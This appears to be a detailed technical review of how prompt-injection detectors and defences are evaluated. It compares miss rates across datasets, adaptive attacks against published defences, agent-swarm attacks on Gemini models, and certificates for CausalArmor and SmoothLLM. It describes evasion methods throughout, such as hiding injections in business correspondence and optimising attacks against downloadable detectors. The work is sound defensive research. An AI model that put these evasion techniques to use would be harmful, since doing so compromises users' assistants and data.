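The Mosscap dataset consists entirely of attempts to get a password out of a model. When other Mosscap prompts were in the training data, the Llama probe missed 0.5 per cent of 27,728 test attacks. If these attacks were independent draws, a developer could certify a missed-attack rate of about 0.6 per cent. A probe trained without Mosscap missed 20.6 per cent of a sample of about 10,000 Mosscap attacks, even though its training data included 16 other datasets, several of them full of attacks.

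On the other five datasets with only malicious prompts, the share of prompts missed ranged from 1.1 per cent for InjecAgent to 57.2 per cent for HarmBench. HarmBench contains harmful requests, so its figure is weak evidence about prompt injection. The LLMail-Inject figure, 28.6 per cent, is more relevant to an email assistant. Assuming that 60 per cent of attacks in a new class would be missed is therefore pessimistic, but not absurdly so.

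### What the probes learn

Fomin suspects that probes learn to recognise datasets as well as attacks. All the emails from the Enron corpus are benign, so a probe can classify them correctly by learning that text laid out like an Enron email is harmless. That rule would protect an inbox poorly, because attacks there also arrive as emails.

The datasets are easy to tell apart: a classifier trained to name the source of a prompt was right 96.6 per cent of the time. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once. Fomin also looked at the 50 features with the most weight in a probe for detecting malicious prompts. Of these, 14 for Llama and 22 for Gemma lost at least half their weight, or changed sign, when one particular dataset was missing from the training data. The cut-off at half is arbitrary,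 and other reasonable choices give between 7 and 28 features for Llama.

None of this proves that these shortcuts cause the drop. When Fomin removed the 14 features, the AUC hardly changed, apparently because other features carried the same information. Removing the directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lowered average accuracy on unseen datasets by 1.75 percentage points, but accuracy rose by 21 points on LLMail-Inject and fell by 34 on InjecAgent. Fomin claims only that the probe seems to use some of the same information to recognise a dataset and to recognise an attack. Seven standard remedies, including reweighting the examples and training the classifier to ignore the source, changed average accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

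Fomin also compared the Llama probe with other detectors, always testing the probe on datasets it had not seen. The table shows the results as percentages. "Indirect" covers injections in emails, code and tables, and "agentic" covers injections in the results of an agent's tool calls.

| Detector | Indirect attacks caught | Agentic attacks caught | Benign inputs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 37.3 | not tested | 0.4 |
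| Llama Guard | 27.4 | not tested | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B as a judge | 7.1 | 21.5 | 4.4 |
| Probe, threshold 0.5 | 66.7 | 99.2 | 6.8 |
| Probe, threshold 0.9 | 53.1 | 91.5 | 3.7 |

Prompt Guard and Llama Guard cannot read tool definitions, so Fomin left them out of the agentic test. The probe's 99.2 per cent result depends on the underlying model. On InjecAgent, the probe caught 98.9 per cent of attacks with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B, although both probes had scored nearly perfectly in cross-validation. The judge's results depended just as heavily on its instructions. Across four versions of its prompt, it caught between 11 and 93 per cent of indirect injections, and the version that caught the most also blocked 91 per cent of benign emails from one dataset.

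### Confident misses

Many companies will install a published detector instead of training one, and choose its threshold using whatever data they have. *Confidently Wrong* simulates this with three detectors: the second version of ProtectAI's detector and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2. It set each detector's threshold to block 1 per cent of benign prompts in a dataset of direct injections, then kept it fixed for everything else. The table gives the percentage of attacks missed.

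| Detector | Direct injections (source) | Harmful text in documents | Changed task in documents | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 55 | 65 | 69 | 14 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 53 | 22 | 69 | 1 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 84 | 90 | 97 | 8 |

All three detectors missed most of the "changed task" attacks, which tell the model to do something that looks innocent, such as answering in emoji or in another language. But they had already missed more than half the attacks in the source dataset, and they did much better on jailbreaks, so detection can also improve when the source changes.

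The jailbreak results show how loose the total variation bound can be. *Confidently Wrong* trained another classifier to tell the source attacks from each of the other three sets, and its AUC was at least 0.99 every time. An AUC that high requires a total variation distance of at least about 0.86 between the two distributions. The bound therefore allows almost any missed-attack rate on jailbreaks, yet the detectors missed only 1 to 14 per cent of them.

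Detectors rated the attacks they missed as almost certainly benign, with an average probability of 0.99 to 1.00 for every detector and dataset with enough misses to measure. This is partly because an attack is missed only if it scores below the detector's threshold, and the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028. But the missed attacks scored lower still, about 0.001 to 0.007 on average. A developer watching for uncertain scores would get no warning of a new kind of attack.

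An experiment with ProtectAI's detector shows why moving from chat prompts to documents matters. The detector gave a set of harmless-sounding injected instructions an average attack probability of 0.52 on their own and 0.07 inside a document. Length did not cause the drop, because the score was 0.007 with 600 characters of coherent text around the instructions but 0.60 with the same amount of neutral padding. Ordinary business correspondence may therefore be one of the best places to hide an attack, even for an attacker who doesn't know about the detector.

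A new threshold wouldn't fix these detectors. When *Confidently Wrong* reset it to block 1 per cent of the benign documents, the detectors missed 68 to 100 per cent of the injections in documents. But a lower threshold would have helped a language model acting as judge catch more of the "changed task" attacks. At its old threshold, the judge missed 80.5 per cent of them while blocking only 0.1 per cent of benign documents, yet it ranked attacks above benign text about 91 per cent of the time.

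Against one small open model with no other protection, 38 per cent of the attacks that ProtectAI's detector missed succeeded, compared with 46 per cent of those it caught, a difference that could easily be chance. In LLMail-Inject, undetected attacks were weaker than detected ones. The results may differ because the LLMail-Inject attacks were reworded to get past a defence, while these were fixed in advance.

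### New subjects and harmless look-alikes

Shire and Kim trained three detectors on about 27,000 examples, five times each, and then tested them on data of other kinds.

The detectors missed only 1 to 4 per cent of attacks obfuscated with look-alike letters, invisible characters or numbers in place of letters. But the training data contained the same three techniques, so the test doesn't measure how well the detectors handle new ones, as Shire and Kim acknowledge.

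Changing the subject of the attacks did more damage, but only to one detector in one field. Shire and Kim had GPT-4o-mini write injections in the vocabulary of medicine, law, finance and programming. DistilBERT, a small neural model, missed less than 1 per cent of the attacks about medicine, law and finance, but 56.5 per cent of those about programming. A much simpler detector based on word counts missed only 8.4 per cent of the programming attacks. DistilBERT's average missed-attack rate over the four fields would be about 14 per cent, which is far higher than its rate in three of them and far lower than its rate in programming.

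Benign inputs can shift too, and a certificate for missed attacks doesn't cover this. Shire and Kim collected 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks, for instance because they discuss system prompts or computer security. An email assistant for a security team would routinely receive such messages. Shire and Kim wrote 600 of the prompts and took the other 872 from public collections. Their best detector, a version of DeBERTa, blocked 1.2 per cent of benign inputs in the ordinary test data but 31 per cent of the public prompts. None of the three detectors had a threshold at which it blocked 10 per cent or fewer of the public prompts and still scored well on the ordinary test.

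### The same defence on other benchmarks

*PIArena* compares the same defences across many benchmarks. The table gives the success rates of fixed attacks in per cent. DataSentinel, PromptGuard and PIGuard are detectors, while *PIArena* classes PISanitizer as a defence that cleans the text before the model reads it.

| Benchmark | No defence | DataSentinel | PromptGuard | PIGuard | PISanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
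| Open-Prompt-Injection | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| SEP | 72 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| InjecAgent | 29 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| AgentDojo | 42 | 32 | 22 | 15 | 7 |
| AgentDyn | 40 | 39 | 28 | 4 | 7 |
| WASP | 37 | 25 | 2 | 0 | 38 |

The benchmarks use different language models, so the safest comparison is between each defence and the undefended rate on the same benchmark. DataSentinel stops every attack on Open-Prompt-Injection but almost none on AgentDyn. PISanitizer is consistently good until WASP, a benchmark of web pages, where it makes no difference. A developer who had tested PromptGuard on the first three benchmarks would have seen no successful attacks and had no reason to expect 28 per cent of attacks to succeed on AgentDyn.

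A change in the surrounding text can be enough to defeat a defence. *PIArena* put the same type of attack, which combines several standard tricks, into short encyclopaedia passages and long government reports. With PromptGuard in place, the attack's success rate was 0 per cent in the passages and 83 per cent in the reports, compared with 89 per cent in the reports with no defence. This may be because PromptGuard can process only a limited amount of text at once.

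Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025), in *PromptSleuth*, found a similar pattern for DataSentinel, which missed none of the attacks in the benchmark published with it, 49 per cent of those in AgentDojo and 67 per cent of those in a broader set they built. The 67 per cent figure needs some caution because their results for the set's three difficulty levels are 0, 55 and 28 per cent, which cannot average 67. The AgentDojo result supports the same conclusion without relying on the set they built.

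### Does broader training data narrow the gap?

The obvious reply is that these detectors were trained on too few kinds of attack. Training on more kinds would surely help against the kinds added. Shire and Kim's obfuscation results fit this, since their detectors handled disguises that had appeared in training. Fomin's results on the Safeguard dataset fit it too. When Safeguard was left out of training, accuracy on it fell only from 97.9 to 96.7 per cent, perhaps because the other datasets contained similar prompts.

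It is less clear that more training data helps against kinds of attack the data still doesn't include. Fomin trained probes on 16 datasets, which is more variety than many developers will have, and tested them on the one left out. The probes still missed a fifth of the attacks in Mosscap and more than a quarter of those in LLMail-Inject. But Fomin did not compare probes trained on 4, 8 and 16 datasets to see whether the gap shrinks, so the study doesn't show what adding another 16 would do.

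The most direct test concerns false alarms. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless prompts that resemble attacks to the training data, similar to the ones they had written for the test. DeBERTa then blocked 0.1 per cent of their own harmless test prompts, down from 48 per cent. On the public prompts the figure barely changed, from 31.4 to 31.0 per cent. Using 100, 200 or 300 extra examples made no clear difference. They did not try adding examples from the public collections, which might well have worked. The experiment therefore counts against adding more examples of the same kind, but a truly varied set might still do better.

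Wang and colleagues propose to rely less on examples. Their detector uses a language model to list the tasks in the input and flags any unrelated to the application's purpose, however the attacker has worded them. With GPT-5-mini it missed 3.4 per cent of attacks on AgentDojo and blocked 2.4 per cent of benign inputs, far better than DataSentinel. These results look promising, although they tested their own method and chose the comparisons. The detector also depends on the attack introducing an unrelated task. *PIArena* includes attacks that plant false information in a document so that the model answers the user's own question wrongly. These attacks succeeded 81 per cent of the time both with no defence and with PIGuard. A detector that looks for unrelated tasks would probably miss many of them too, because the planted text is about what the user asked.

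## What happens when the attacker responds to the defence?

The senders who hid instructions in calendar invitations would have done so whatever detector the email assistant had. Other attackers decide what to send only after the developer has released the detector. A missed-attack rate of 1 per cent under the source distribution $Q$ affects how long these attackers have to search for an email that gets through, but it doesn't limit how often they succeed, because they can keep sending any email that works.

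### A hundred tries

Suppose first that a sender is persistent but learns nothing. Each email is a fresh, independent draw from $Q$, and the detector misses it with probability $R$. The probability that at least one of $k$ emails gets through is

$$S(k)=1-(1-R)^k.$$

If $R$ is 1 per cent, the chance of at least one miss is about 63 per cent for 100 emails and 95 per cent for 300. The closed-world model still holds, and the certificate is correct, because the detector misses one email in 100 on average. But the customer will probably suffer a breach. To keep that chance below 5 per cent for 100 emails, the detector could miss at most about 0.05 per cent of attacks. Certifying that rate would take about 5,800 test attacks without a miss instead of 300.

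The tries may not be independent. If the sender mails the same text 100 times and the detector always classifies it the same way, the chance of success stays at 1 per cent. Differences between customers also lower the 63 per cent chance. In the extreme case, the detector misses every attack on 1 per cent of customers and none on the rest, so 100 tries on the same customer are no more likely to succeed than one.

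An adaptive sender uses what they learn about the defence to change the next email. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that people use "adaptive" in two senses. A "defense-adaptive" attacker knows how the defence works, perhaps from reading the detector's documentation, but may get only one attempt. An "iterative-adaptive" attacker keeps querying the target and revises the attack after each result, and may never have heard of the detector. Either kind of attacker makes the distribution of emails in deployment depend on the detector.

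The closed-world model also assumes that after the first success the sender goes back to drawing emails at random from $Q$, whereas a real sender would reuse the email that worked. At a 1 per cent miss rate, a blind search takes 100 tries on average. If the sender then mails 10,000 copies of the successful email, about 99 per cent of the whole campaign gets through. A certified rate of 1 per cent therefore means only that a blind search will take at least 100 tries on average, and an attacker who learns from failures may need far fewer.

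### Twelve published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt. Ten were mainly for prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, for jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, and these attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

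They tested seven of the defences on 80 AgentDojo cases with several models. The table compares AgentDojo's fixed, ready-made attack message with an automated search in which a language model revised the injection after seeing the results of earlier attempts. The search could make up to 800 queries per case. All figures are percentages, and the last column gives the share of AgentDojo's ordinary user tasks that the agent completed.

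| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed / adaptive | GPT-5 Mini: fixed / adaptive | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 / 100 | 0 / 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 / 99 | 0 / 47 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 / 95 | 0 / 69 | 73 |
| PromptGuard | 26 / 94 | 0 / 75 | 72 |
| Model Armor | 28 / 90 | 0 / 56 | 59 |
| Protect AI | 15 / 90 | 0 / 81 | 39 |
| MELON | 0 / 89 | 0 / 71 | 58 |
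| PIGuard | 0 / 71 | 0 / 49 | 39 |

The GPT-5 Mini results show how little a fixed attack can reveal. The fixed attack never succeeded against this model, even with no defence. If the 80 cases were independent draws, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its success rate would be about 3.7 per cent in every row, but adaptive attacks succeeded in 47 to 81 per cent of cases in the same rows. Because the fixed attack gave every defence the same score, a developer could not have used it to choose between them.

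PIGuard held up best with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the agent completed only 39 per cent of its tasks with PIGuard running, compared with 74 per cent without it. Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear whether the detectors would keep their modest robustness at a tolerable false-alarm rate.

The other five defences did no better, including DataSentinel, which was trained against an adaptive attacker from the start. Meta SecAlign, the model trained to resist injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2 per cent on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search raised it to 96 per cent. Attacks succeeded 98 per cent of the time against RPO, and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, another training method.

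Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but were not told which defences might be running. The competition and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. At least one participant broke each of them, while the search broke 69 per cent. Three participants attempted all 29. The best broke 75 per cent, and the other two broke fewer than the search. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that comparing hundreds of people with one run of the search slightly favours the people. Several independent runs would probably have broken more scenarios.

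Success rates per submission were often very low. Against MELON they ranged from 0.0 to 2.4 per cent, depending on the model, but people still found 69 successful injections. Some rates were higher with a defence than without one. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8 per cent of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard and 9.3 per cent without it. The rate depends on who took part, how hard they tried and how often they resubmitted something that already worked, so this difference doesn't show that PromptGuard helps attackers.

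### Comparing the strongest attacks

AgentDojo's ready-made message is a weak baseline, so better fixed attacks might close part of the gap in the table. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the most successful of several fixed attacks on each defence with the most successful of six adaptive ones, using tasks from AgentDojo and two small open models.

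Averaged over the defences, the attack success rate rose from 21.7 to 41.8 per cent on Qwen3-4B and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B. Nasr and colleagues found much larger gaps. Fixed attacks had low success rates against PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50 per cent of the time.

The two rates come from different sets of cases. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive attacks on only 40, because running them all would have cost too much. They chose those 40 from cases on which each model was vulnerable, so the fixed attacks might also have done better there than on the full set. The adaptive attacks' 41.8 per cent success rate is about 17 successes, and if they had failed on all of the other 380 cases, their overall rate would have been 4 per cent. That is very unlikely, but it shows why the 20-point gap does not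 estimate what adaptation adds on a typical task. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would give a fairer comparison.

### What training gained for Gemini

A developer can also use adaptive attacks to train a model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind did this. The attacker's goal was to make Gemini send out private information, such as a passport number, after reading a planted email or calendar entry. The attacker could practise on invented conversations but did not know the real conversation or the secret, so each attack had to work on examples the attacker had not seen.

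Shi and colleagues first tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0, each against three automated attacks. For each of the 24 combinations, they compared attacks optimised on the undefended model with adaptive attacks, which were optimised on the defended one. The adaptive attacks did at least as well in 16 combinations and worse in the other eight. They suspect that the defended model gave the attack search poor feedback while remaining vulnerable. A failed adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence of safety, and a sensible test includes both kinds of attack.

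Google trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with correct responses. When Shi and colleagues replayed 1,799 prompts with attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92 to 18 per cent. They then ran new attacks against Gemini 2.5. The table gives each method's best success rate, in per cent.

| Attack method | Email: Gemini 2.0 / 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 / 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
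| TAP | 99.8 / 53.6 | 100 / 94.6 |
| Actor Critic | 66.2 / 40.8 | 96.8 / 59.6 |
| Beam Search | 74.8 / 4.2 | 98.6 / 0 |

Training reduced the average attack success rate by 47 percentage points, and Google says it did not noticeably harm the model's general abilities. But an attacker can choose the most effective method, TAP, against which the rate fell by 46 points for the email tool and only 5 for the calendar tool. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so some protection carried over to an unfamiliar tool, though very little against TAP.

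The replayed prompts covered other tools, so the 18 and 94.6 per cent figures are not directly comparable. Shi and colleagues still say that without new attacks they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness. Training and testing also used the same three attack methods, and the researchers call protection against unknown methods "unquantifiable".

A warning in the prompt not to reveal private information considerably reduced TAP's calendar success rate, to 10.8 per cent on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2 per cent on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues caution that the warning probably suits their simple test, in which the attacker needs only one tool call, but could get in the way when a user wants to share private data.

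### Training against an imagined attacker

DataSentinel (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) is a detector designed for an attacker who adapts to the defence. It prompts a language model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection. If the key is missing from the answer, the detector flags the text as containing an instruction that the model followed instead. Because detection depends on the model following injected instructions, Liu, Jia and colleagues trained it to follow them more readily than an ordinary model would.

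In simplified form, their training objective is

$$\min_{d}\Big[\operatorname*{average}_{i}\;\max_{x}\,A_i(x,d)+\beta\,F(d)\Big].$$

Here $A_i(x,d)$ measures how well an injected text $x$ evades detector $d$ while making the application carry out the attacker's task $i$. $F(d)$ measures the detector's errors on clean text, and $\beta$ sets their weight. The maximum is inside the minimum, so the objective scores each detector against the attacker's best response to it. Ordinary training has no such maximum because it scores every detector on the same fixed set of attacks.

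Nobody can compute the maximum exactly because there are too many possible texts, so Liu and colleagues approximated it by alternating between improving the attack and improving the detector for three rounds. To save time, they let the simulated attacker change only a short string placed before the injected instruction, and required the same string for every task. They acknowledge that these restrictions may make the attacker weaker.

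In its developers' tests, the detector missed at most 7 per cent of existing attacks and raised almost no false alarms. The developers also designed three new adaptive attacks, assuming the attacker knew everything except the secret key. The detector missed at most 6 per cent of these for six of the seven types of user task. For the seventh, sentiment analysis, it missed 87 per cent when the attacker's task was also sentiment analysis. A version trained without the simulated attacker did much worse on adaptive attacks.

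Nasr and colleagues later got past DataSentinel in every case they tried, and concluded that its check for a changed task can fail when the attacker adapts to it. The detector had also missed about half of AgentDojo's fixed attacks in tests by Wang and colleagues, so attackers did not always need to adapt. DataSentinel's training assumes that future attackers resemble the simulated one. This is a weaker assumption, and probably a better one, than assuming that future attacks resemble a fixed set, but the training cannot test it.

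Training against a more successful simulated attacker doesn't necessarily produce a better defence. In *PIPETTE*, He and colleagues compared two programs that generate attacks for training. On Qwen3-4B, one succeeded 68.75 per cent of the time during training and the other 33.39 per cent. They trained an agent on each program's attacks and tested both agents on three unfamiliar kinds of attack. The strongest kind succeeded 47.5 per cent of the time against the agent trained on the more successful program's attacks and 27.5 per cent against the other agent. They attribute this to such programs finding one approach that works and repeatedly rewording it, so thousands of training examples may teach the agent to resist only that approach.

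Both papers by He and colleagues propose training on a wider variety of approaches. The method in *PIPETTE* held the success rate of adaptive attacks on AgentDojo to between 0 and 10 per cent on three models. The earlier method, RETA, kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10 per cent, with averages of 2.92 and 3.75 per cent on two models. If each attack ran on the same 40 cases, those averages would mean 7 and 9 successes in 240 attempts. An attacker who tried all six could then break as many as 7 or 9 of the 40 cases, or about 18 and 23 per cent, if each success fell on a different case. The results are encouraging, but in both papers the defence's developers chose the attacks and ran the tests.

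### Resistance by number of attempts

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report results for much newer models. They work at Google DeepMind, so the Gemini results are a developer's own figures. They report that fewer than 1 per cent of the attacks carried over from a large public competition now succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, so prompt injection looks almost solved by that measure.

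The attacker is a group of 16 language-model agents that share notes and see one another's best attempts. Each agent may query the defended model up to 20 times per scenario, so the group has at most 320 queries. There are 100 scenarios, and the attacker wins one by getting the model to make a particular tool call unrelated to the user's request. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which every attempt failed. Gemini 4 Argon was the strongest attacker tested, and Gemini 3.6 Flash was a weaker one.

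| Defended model | Weaker attacker, 150 queries | Strongest attacker, 150 queries | Strongest attacker, up to 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack from the weaker attacker, but the stronger one succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 queries and in 34 by the end. The scenarios and the defended model were the same, so a resistance rate depends on the attacker and the query budget as well as the model. Differences of a few percentage points mean little, though, because the paper gives both 11 and 17 per cent for Gemini 3.6 Flash defending against 3.8 Flash, apparently with the same settings.

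The persistence formula helps interpret the last two columns. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 150 queries in 34 per cent of scenarios, which fits a constant attack success probability of about 0.7 per cent per query. That rate predicts that it would resist 320 queries in 10 per cent of scenarios, which matches the test result. Gemini 4 Argon's result at 150 queries fits a rate of about 0.09 per cent, which predicts 74 per cent resistance at 320 queries, compared with 66 per cent in the test. The faster decline might mean that the agents were learning, but with 100 scenarios it could also be chance. In either case, a model that resists more than 99 per cent of individual attempts can still be compromised in most scenarios if the attacker is allowed a few hundred attempts.

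The attacker also became much more effective when it could learn from one scenario to the next. Gemini 4 Argon attacked 3.8 Flash in two runs, both starting with no stored strategies. In the first run, the attacker could not save strategies, and 3.8 Flash resisted 150 queries in 35 per cent of scenarios. In the second, the attacker could save a strategy after each success, and that figure fell to 5 per cent. The 100 scenarios in the second run were therefore not independent, because the early ones affected the later ones.

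Kurakin and colleagues produced these figures with the protections that surround Gemini switched off, so the figures do not describe the model as customers use it. They also chose harmless tool calls as the attacker's goals, so that the test would measure whether a model ignores planted instructions rather than whether it recognises danger. A model might refuse to forward a contact list, for example, but agree to log someone's blood pressure. In a separate test with the surrounding protections on, GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash on 80 AgentDojo scenarios and succeeded in 6 of them within 25 queries. The attacker, goals and budget also differed between the two tests, so the lower rate can't be attributed to the protections alone.

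### Are the attackers unrealistically strong?

One objection to these results is that few real attackers have such advantages. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant usually can't see its reasoning, doesn't learn the detector's score and may never find out whether the attack worked. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the automated search received the detectors' confidence scores. Kurakin and colleagues scored each new attempt by how close it came to the target. A criminal who sent 300 suspicious emails to one inbox would also risk being noticed, while a failed query in either test only used up computing time.

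Nasr and colleagues deliberately allow attackers a large budget because their stated aim is to find out whether a defence works and "not to study how hard it is to break". They argue that a defence should not count as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can defeat it in a day. This is a reasonable standard for a claim of robustness, but it doesn't predict how often attacks will succeed in practice. A 90 per cent success rate after up to 800 queries does not mean that 90 per cent of the malicious emails in an inbox will succeed.

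The attacks needed fairly small budgets. In the AgentDojo tests, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110 for every combination of model and defence. These medians leave out scenarios that the search never broke, so the typical number over all scenarios is higher. Shi and colleagues put the cost of a highly successful attack on undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash at less than $10.

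Feedback is also easier to get than the objection implies, because the attacker doesn't have to practise on the victim. Anyone can buy the email assistant, send attacks to their own account and watch what it does. If the company uses a published detector such as PromptGuard or PIGuard, the attacker can download a copy, query it without limit and read its exact scores. Shi and colleagues partly used this approach against Gemini, optimising their attacks on invented conversations and measuring their success on different ones.

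Withholding some information from the attacker helped only a little where researchers tried it. Hiding the defended model's reasoning from the attacker raised the resistance of the four Gemini models by 2 to 12 percentage points. The search succeeded against MELON 76 per cent of the time without information about how MELON worked, and 95 per cent of the time with it. An attacker with no access to the product would get no feedback at all, and neither test covered that case.

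The objection is strongest for a private system that the attacker cannot buy or copy, such as an internal assistant whose owner watches for repeated failures. An attacker may be unable to make 300 tries against such a system, so the resistance rates after 150 or 320 queries are probably too pessimistic for it. The objection is much weaker for a product on open sale. Even where it holds, it doesn't restore the 1 per cent certificate, which requires attackers to ignore the detector completely, because an attacker who gets only 20 tries and sees only whether each one worked can still change the next email in response.

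## Which guarantees do not need a representative attack set?

Even when attackers may adapt to a defence, its developer can still prove claims about it that are not averages over attacks. These guarantees differ in which attacks they cover.

| The guarantee covers | Example | What has to be true of future attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks sampled from a source | The detector misses at most 1 per cent of attacks from $Q$ | They follow $Q$ |
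| Every attack in a modelled class | Any attack that usually fails once a few of its characters change will fail at least 95 per cent of the time | They belong to the class |
| Every possible input | The assistant never sends mail to an address outside an approved list | Nothing |

Statistical certificates belong in the top row, whether they come from a count of misses or a conformal threshold. A guarantee for a modelled class doesn't depend on how often attackers use each attack, but someone has to check that real attacks belong to the class. For CausalArmor and SmoothLLM, the evidence for this comes from attacks that researchers already had, so their guarantees still seem to rely on the closed-world assumption.

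### CausalArmor's exponential bound

A successful injection makes an agent do something that the user's request alone would not have led it to do. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, turn this into a test. Whenever the agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending or writing something, the defence measures how much each part of the context contributed to the choice. For a part $X$ of the context $C$ and a proposed action $Y$, the contribution is

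$$\Delta_X(Y)=\log P(Y\mid C)-\log P(Y\mid C\setminus X),$$

where $C\setminus X$ is the context without $X$. If the agent would forward the contact list with probability 0.8 after reading a newsletter and 0.001 without it, the newsletter's contribution is about 6.7. A smaller model estimates the probabilities, since many hosted models don't report them. If an untrusted text contributed more than the user's request, a language model rewrites that text to remove any instructions. The defence then blanks out the agent's later reasoning, and the agent chooses again.

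For an episode of $T$ steps and a set $\mathcal{Y}_{\text{mal}}$ of malicious actions, Kim and colleagues prove that

$$\Pr(\text{attack succeeds})\le T\cdot|\mathcal{Y}_{\text{mal}}|\cdot e^{-(\beta+\gamma)}.$$

The margins $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from two assumptions. The first is that, without the rewritten text, the log-probability of the action the user wants would exceed that of any malicious action by at least $\beta$. The second is that the rewritten text adds at least $\gamma$ to this gap. The wanted action is then at least $e^{\beta+\gamma}$ times as likely as any malicious one, so each malicious action has a probability of at most $e^{-(\beta+\gamma)}$. Summing this over malicious actions and steps gives the bound.

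The bound is useful only when the margins are large. With 10 steps and 5 malicious actions, $\beta+\gamma=4$ gives a bound of 92 per cent. Reducing it to 1 per cent requires a sum of about 8.5, which makes the wanted action 5,000 times as likely as any malicious one.

The bound depends mainly on the assumption about $\gamma$, which is close to assuming that the rewriting succeeded. The detection threshold doesn't appear in the bound. If an attacker spread an instruction over several emails, so that none contributed more than the user's request, the defence would rewrite nothing and there would be no reason to expect the assumption to hold. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, although they found the defence robust to attacks over several turns in AgentDojo. They also define $|\mathcal{Y}_{\text{mal}}|$ as the number of malicious tools, but an email assistant uses the same tool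 to write to a colleague and to an attacker. Counting every possible message and recipient instead would make the bound useless.

The evidence given for the two assumptions is that agents do well on benign tasks and that, in AgentDojo, rewriting makes the user's request the main influence again. Neither result gives a value for $\beta+\gamma$, and the AgentDojo attacks came from only three templates. A developer could estimate the margins from such runs, but using the estimate for next month's emails would require assuming that rewriting will work equally well on them, which is the closed-world assumption again.

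In a simulated shop where the attacker could read the conversation and edit the product catalogue, CausalArmor cut the attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro from 89 to 3.7 per cent, while benign task completion fell only from 73.6 to 71.0 per cent. Kim and colleagues call their guarantee conditional and say that CausalArmor should not be the only defence against highly adaptive attackers. They also advise developers to keep the smaller model's identity secret, because an attacker with a copy could optimise against it. The margins may therefore depend on what the attacker knows.

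### A certificate for SmoothLLM

SmoothLLM defends against jailbreaks in which an attacker adds a suffix to a harmful request to make the model comply. It makes $N$ copies of the prompt, changes a random share of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. The attack succeeds only if more than half of the copies produce a harmful answer.

The original certificate assumed that a suffix always fails once at least $k$ of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on two small models and found that the success rate falls gradually instead of dropping to zero. They therefore use a weaker assumption. A suffix is $(k,\varepsilon)$-unstable if it succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$ once at least $k$ of its characters have changed. Let $X$ be the number of suffix characters that change in one copy, and $h$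 the probability that the copy is harmless. Then

$$h\ge(1-\varepsilon)\Pr(X\ge k),\qquad \Pr(\text{defence succeeds})=\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}h^t(1-h)^{N-t}.$$

SmoothLLM makes the random changes itself, so the developer can calculate $\Pr(X\ge k)$ exactly, but the values of $k$ and $\varepsilon$ have to come from data. Kumarappan and Mehrotra work through an example with Llama 2 and GCG, an attack that uses a model's gradients to search for suffixes. They fit the curve $0.292e^{-0.376k}+0.013$ to the attack's success rate after $k$ changes, and the curve drops below 5 per cent at $k=6$. In a prompt of 240 characters with a 100-character suffix, changing 24 characters alters at least 6 in the suffix about 98 per cent of the time. So $h$ is at least 0.93, and with 10 copies the formula gives the defence a success probability above 99.99 per cent, compared with a target of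 95 per cent.

The fitted curve is not enough to establish that figure, because $\varepsilon$ is defined for a single suffix and the curve averages over many. If every suffix succeeds in 5 per cent of altered copies, the vote almost always stops the attack. If instead one suffix in 20 succeeds in every copy and the rest succeed in none, the average is still 5 per cent, but the vote always fails on that one suffix, however many copies SmoothLLM makes, and an attacker who found it would keep using it.

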